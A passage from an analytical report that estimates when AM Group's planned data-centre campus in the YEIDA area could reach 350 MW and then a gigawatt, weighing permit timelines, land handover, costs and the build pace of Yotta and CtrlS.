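The fast case also makes other optimistic assumptions. D1 has 28.8 MW, so AM Group would have to build the equivalent of about twelve of them at once, each as quickly as Yotta's self-declared record. The permits would take two months only if the drawings and environmental studies were already done. The group would also need money for the building by February 2027, when its founders have their own loan to deal with. At the building costs discussed earlier, 350 MW would cost roughly $2–5 billion before any chips,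 and the racks would cost another $11–13 billion by the following March.

The five months between allotment and possession come from YEIDA's ordinary timetable, but YEIDA could move faster for the largest investment the state has ever announced. If it handed over the land by the end of January 2027 and everything else went as fast as possible, the 350 MW would be running at the end of January 2029. AM Group could then open a few halls early and report some working capacity in 2028. It could also declare the target met once the building had power but no chips, which would save two months.

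If, more typically, the allotment letter comes in January 2027 and YEIDA then takes its usual five months, the same steps end in June 2029 in the fast case and August 2030 in the slower one. The 350 MW is therefore much more likely to arrive in 2029 or 2030 than in 2028. The state's own target of 250 MW by January 2028 is not achievable, because only 13 months remain and Yotta needed 20 months for a building with about a ninth of that capacity.

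### The full gigawatt

If the first phase opened in June 2029, AM Group would have 18 months to add the other 650 MW before the end of 2030:

$$\frac{650 \text{ MW}}{1.5 \text{ years}} \approx 433 \text{ MW per year}$$

That is about as much capacity as all of India's developers together added in the year to March 2026. One company could add that much if it started the later buildings well before the first ones opened, but it would have to order transformers and raise most of the money before the site earned any income.

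A more realistic pace is that of CtrlS, which will add about 275 MW a year, supported by a hyperscaler's lease, if it meets ICRA's forecast. At that rate, AM Group would need another two years and four months after the first phase, and would reach the full gigawatt between late 2031 and early 2033. A hyperscaler's lease in the next few months would make the earlier date more likely, because it would help AM Group borrow and give contractors a reason to prioritise the site. Without a lease, AM Group would have little reason to hurry, since empty halls lose money and chips lose value from the day they arrive.
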